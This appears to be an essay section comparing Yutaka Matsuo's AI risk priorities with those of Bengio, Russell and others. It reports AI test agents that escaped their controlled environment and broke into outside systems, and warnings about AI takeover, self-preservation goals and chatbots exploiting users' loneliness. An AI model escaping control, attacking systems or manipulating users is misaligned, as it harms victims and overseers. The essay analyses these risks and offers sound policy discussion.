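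A system that designs its successor could in principle remain a tool, so self-improvement doesn't necessarily mean loss of control. But while nobody knew how to build such a system, Matsuo's other premises only had to hold for systems that people designed. Now they also have to hold for systems that AI helped to design, which is a much stronger assumption.

### What he has said since

In 2017, Matsuo still treated the fear as a recurring feature of AI booms. In his keynote that year for the railway company JR East, *人工知能は人間を超えるか*, he said that talk of AI surpassing or attacking people had been around since the first boom, in a field prone to excessive expectations. He made an exception for what deep learning could do, but not for the danger.

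Matsuo held on to the distinction between intelligence and life for longer. In December 2020 he still held that intelligence as such should work for any purpose, not only survival. He was explaining why machines could surpass people, not whether they would stay under control. But the same idea can support the opposite conclusion, because intelligence that can serve any purpose can also serve a harmful or badly specified one.

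There is no known statement by Matsuo since 2022 on loss of control, human extinction or the dangers of superintelligence. This is weak evidence that he has made none, because he often speaks to newspapers, companies and government bodies, mostly in Japanese. He had obvious opportunities to return to the subject in the 2025 review of Kurzweil's book and the *Nikkei* interview, both listed by Matsuo Lab.

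In a February 2026 survey of AI research, the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a government body that funds research, included unexpected behaviour and loss of control in its table of AI risks. Under that heading it listed superintelligence and the generation of inappropriate sub-goals. The second is essentially the objection to Matsuo's tool argument. The survey is not evidence of what Matsuo thinks, but its table includes a risk that most of his committee's experts dismissed in 2016.

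In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their controlled environment and broke into outside systems, as TV Asahi reported. On 12 September, Amodei called for AI to be improved more slowly, warning that it might be able to take over the whole internet within six months to a year. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support for his call. No public response from Matsuo to any of this has surfaced.

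Matsuo maintained the separation of intelligence from life until at least the end of 2020. He last stated the tool argument explicitly in the ministry slides of early 2016. The committee paper weakened it that September, but he never openly gave it up. He first found it hard to imagine AI that creates AI, then co-signed the narrower claim that nobody yet knew how to do it, which no longer holds. It is unclear whether he has changed his mind about any of these premises since 2022. He gave no probability of losing control in any of these statements.

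## How Matsuo's priorities compare with those of Western safety advocates

Matsuo puts the economic use of AI first, and he co-signed a paper that ranks misuse by people ahead of danger from the machines themselves. Safety advocates such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put preventing catastrophe first. But in 2016 many Western experts agreed with Matsuo, and the paper he signed listed Bengio among them, so it is hard to treat this as a disagreement between Japan and the West.

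### Why he puts productivity first

In his 2015 interview with NIRA, Matsuo called AI a trump card for raising productivity in an ageing Japan that had few other bright prospects. He thought Japan needed AI more than countries with plenty of workers did, and that it had to compete actively and win. He believed Japan could catch up in about two years if it trained enough engineers in deep learning.

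In his July 2016 slides, Matsuo wrote that Japan needed people to do physical work but had no shortage of mental work. On farms, skilled robots could weed, harvest and bring fallow fields back into use. In care, they could give people more independence by helping them move about and get to the toilet. In reactor decommissioning, they could keep workers out of dangerous places and finish the job sooner. Companies could then export the machines.

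These are good examples because they don't depend on any forecast about AGI. Old reactors need dismantling whether or not the singularity is coming. But language models arrived before the robots, and they do the office work that Matsuo had said was not in short supply.

His case for productivity therefore had to change. In a memo to a government panel dated 29 March 2023, Matsuo (2023) expected AI to have some effect on all white-collar work within two or three years. He now argued that Japan had been slow to digitise but might leap ahead with computers that take instructions in ordinary language. He said Japan could build a large language model, build services on foreign ones, or encourage people to use them. A model similar to ChatGPT would cost tens of billions of yen, and the leaders would move further ahead while Japan built it, but he considered this a low price for entering the competition.

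Two months later, the AI Strategy Council, with Matsuo as chair, described falling behind as a risk in its own right. In *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023) ("Provisional summary of issues concerning AI"), the members warned that a country with no hand in developing AI might struggle to understand its technical risks. Foreign suppliers might cut off their services, and Japanese productivity might lag. The council also listed seven risks from using AI:

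- leaks of confidential or personal information
- more sophisticated crime
- disinformation that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- harm to schooling, such as pupils using AI for homework
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

The members wrote that they had broadly listed the risks conceivable at the time, but loss of control is not among them. They wrote the text jointly and it is mostly about generative AI, so it is better evidence of what Matsuo would put his name to than of how he ranks the risks himself.

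### Misuse before runaway machines

The ranking goes back to the 2016 ethics paper, in which Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues wrote that the risk from the people involved with AI was more realistic, and needed attention sooner, than the risk of AI modifying itself beyond human control. People decide what AI is for, so they can put it to very different uses.

One of the committee's cases came from Dallas, where police killed a barricaded suspect in July 2016 by sending in a robot with a bomb and detonating it. The committee conceded that this was perhaps not AI, since an officer steered the robot by remote control. But it wanted early international discussion of military AI, and suggested that Japan might become known as a country that uses AI peacefully.

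The other case was emotional attachment, which the committee thought had received too little attention. People empathise too readily with anything that can hold a conversation. Owners had held funerals for Sony's robot dogs, and a television documentary had shown men who had fallen in love with the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice and couldn't give it up. The committee feared that more capable systems would get people to buy things, do wrong or fall in love. It asked how far society should respect a person's choices once technology can control them.

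That was a perceptive worry to have six years before ChatGPT. It also makes the ranking less clear, because nobody has to intend the harm. If a company rewards a chatbot for keeping users talking, the chatbot may learn to exploit their loneliness. This is the problem of giving an AI the wrong objective, which the committee had classed as a risk from AI itself.

The committee's remedy was a code of ethics for people who work on AI, which the society published in draft on 6 June 2016. Its ten articles cover contribution to humanity, honest conduct, fairness, constant self-improvement, verification and warning, educating society, obeying the law, respect for others, respect for their privacy, and accountability. The code wasn't written chiefly with catastrophic risks in mind, but the article on verification and warning would oblige a researcher who found evidence of one to speak up.

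Matsuo's later remarks fit the same order. At the April 2024 round table, the moderator asked what the singularity would mean for humanity. Matsuo replied that it was not necessarily a good idea to start there, because the discussion would drift, according to the Japan Economic Foundation's English transcript. He wanted to start with industries where AI could already raise productivity. On risk, he called for research into what data models learn from, and into guardrails against output that could lead to danger or discrimination. ("Not using AI" as a risk also came up, but that was another panellist, Akiko Murakami.)

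### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported both. The May signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

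It isn't known whether Matsuo signed either document, and he has no known comments on them. He must have been aware of the pause letter by late May, because an annex to the council's paper summarises it and notes that prominent AI researchers had signed. The members took no position on it. Matsuo's own memo doesn't mention a pause, but he wrote it in the same month as the letter, possibly before he had seen the letter.

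### Bengio, LeCun and Ng

When the 2016 committee cited Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as fellow sceptics, Matsuo was close to the mainstream of deep learning research on this question.

Bengio changed his mind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names him and Geoffrey Hinton among the leading signatories. By October 2026 he had gone much further. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories.

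Bengio's change of mind is the most useful comparison for Matsuo because the two men started from almost the same argument. Bengio, who already understood deep learning and did not dislike it, had said that machines would lack the desire to survive. He later came to think that they might acquire goals of self-preservation. If he was right to change his mind, Matsuo's 2016 argument needs at least an update.

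One person's change of mind can't settle a technical question, though, and others didn't follow him in 2023. Dawn (2023) reported that the center singled out Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, for not signing. In September 2026, Western critics of a different kind, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender, were still objecting. They argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026) ("Opinion: Is 'superintelligence' near? Don't fall for AI companies' hype") that talk of a "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. They attributed that summer's hacking incident to poor security. Their view is fairly close to the 2016 committee's emphasis on the people behind the machine.

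### Where they disagree

Matsuo has given no probability of catastrophe. The 2016 committee thought the risk unrealistic for the time being, though not zero. Bengio told The Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. The committee and Bengio could hold these positions and still agree on the probability. A person may reasonably call a 1 percent chance unrealistic in everyday speech, but with eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Ranking misuse as more realistic therefore doesn't show that it deserves more attention.

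Matsuo expects AGI but has given no date comparable to Bengio's. In the same interview, Bengio thought five to ten years very plausible and wanted people to prepare in case it was three. At a startup event in April 2026, Matsuo said that "sooner or later" there would be versatile AI as intelligent as humans, and that people should use it to benefit society, according to Asia News Network's *SusHi Tech Tokyo 2026* (2026). The short news report mentions no danger from it, but he was there to talk about university startups.

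**Should developers slow down?** Bengio signed the pause letter. Demis Hassabis, Altman and Musk backed Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, as MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reported in *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026) ("Sworn enemies draw together: the oddity of AI giants all calling for a 'slowdown'"). Since 2015, Matsuo has urged Japan, which he thinks is far behind, to speed up. He has made no known statement on whether those in the lead should slow down.

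Russell says companies must prove that their AI is safe and benefits people. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) ("It's time to get rid of the CEO"), he endorsed allowing AGI only once there is a way to make it safe that scientists find convincing and the public broadly accepts. He admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI but fairly simple to define for an aeroplane. The council that Matsuo chaired preferred to begin with existing law and have developers and users assess their own risks.

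Matsuo has not addressed the burden of proof for AGI, but an example he gave the round table suggests his instincts. Lawyers had said that Singapore's copyright law might apply to a Japanese company that trained AI on a server there. Matsuo thought there was almost no real risk of this, but the mere possibility made things difficult for the person in charge of the project. He wanted the government to set precedents so that work could go ahead. This is sensible for a copyright dispute, where a court can correct a mistake afterwards, but Russell is asking about mistakes that may be impossible to correct.

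According to the Boston Global Forum's *Advanced AI Technologies for Government 24/7* (2025), Matsuo said in April 2025 that researchers still did not fully understand how large neural networks work, although they were gradually learning more. By Russell's standard, this incomplete understanding is a reason to wait.

### Is the difference cultural?

In 2023 the council called Doraemon and Astro Boy, the friendly robots of Japanese comics, an intangible asset because they had given the public a picture of humans and machines living together. The 2016 committee had also pointed to popular culture, blaming Hollywood for much of the fear of AI.

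Japanese popular culture, such as Doraemon, may help explain why the Japanese public receives AI warmly, but it explains experts' conclusions poorly. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who helped Matsuo start the Whole Brain Architecture group, grew up in the same culture. By 2017 he was explaining existential risk and instrumental goals to an American interviewer, and he came to treat superintelligence as a grave risk. His later research programme, "post-singularity symbiosis", starts from the possibility that people will be unable to fully control a superintelligence, and studies how humanity could survive alongside it. LeCun and Ng reached Matsuo's view although neither grew up in Japan. These cases show that culture didn't determine any of these experts' views, though they are too few to rule out an average difference between countries.

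National interest explains some of the evidence better, though it accounts for Matsuo's enthusiasm more easily than for his silence about slowing frontier AI development. An adviser to a country that is short of workers and has no leading AI company has good reason to talk about adoption. But national interest could also have been a reason to support the pause letter, since a six-month halt to training above the level of GPT-4 would have held back the leading American companies while Japan caught up.

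His ties to industry are also relevant. He is an outside director of SoftBank, which has a large financial stake in AI. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, put its total investment in OpenAI at $64.6 billion, for roughly 13 percent of the company. Matsuo joined the board in 2019, three years after the ethics paper and four years after the NIRA interview, so the seat can't have produced his original ranking. But he already had other industry ties, including joint research with Toyota and Microsoft listed in his July 2016 slides. By April 2026 his laboratory had produced 42 startups.

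Having a stake in AI does not reliably stop people from warning about its dangers, either. Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement. On 4 October 2026 Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, told an audience in Kyoto that superintelligence could be "super dangerous" if the wrong people had it. He wanted governments to trust one another enough to keep it under control. As Constantin noted, SoftBank's spending has not slowed. Son worries about who has the technology, which puts him closer to the 2016 committee than to Bengio.

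The remaining explanation is that Matsuo judged the technology differently, and this seems the best explanation of his priorities in 2015 and 2016. He gave technical reasons for his view in those years, many specialists accepted similar ones, and his priorities follow naturally from them. The explanation is less useful for the years since 2022, because he has made no known statement in that period on whether he still holds those reasons.

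### How well his ordering stands up

The best case for Matsuo's ordering starts with where a Japanese adviser has influence. Japan doesn't train the most powerful models, so a warning from one may do little to slow development in California, whereas advice on care robots or fraud can make a difference at home. Misuse is also already happening, so governments can learn from actual cases. The council added that people who don't build AI may find it hard to understand its risks, and safety advocates should take that point seriously. Growth also helps with the side effects. The 2016 committee argued that a growing country has far more options than a stagnant one for redistributing income to people who lose their jobs.

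However, few of the benefits Matsuo expects from AI require superintelligence. A machine that picks tomatoes or lifts a patient doesn't have to be smarter than its owner, and a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected most such work. He might answer that highly dexterous household robots need better general models. But if most of the applications don't, Japan could pursue nearly everything on his 2016 list and still support Bengio's position on frontier AI, without choosing which comes first.

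The ranking also depended on a judgement about timing that was ten years old in September 2026. The committee was right that misuse needed attention earlier, but preparing for a later danger can take a long time and has to be finished before the danger arrives. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents makes it harder to treat AI that acts outside human control as a distant problem, since no person told them to attack. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition attributed the break-in to a model that had gone wrong in training rather than one that was too clever. That explanation offers some reassurance about superintelligence but very little about control, because it means a system can escape its makers' control without being especially intelligent.
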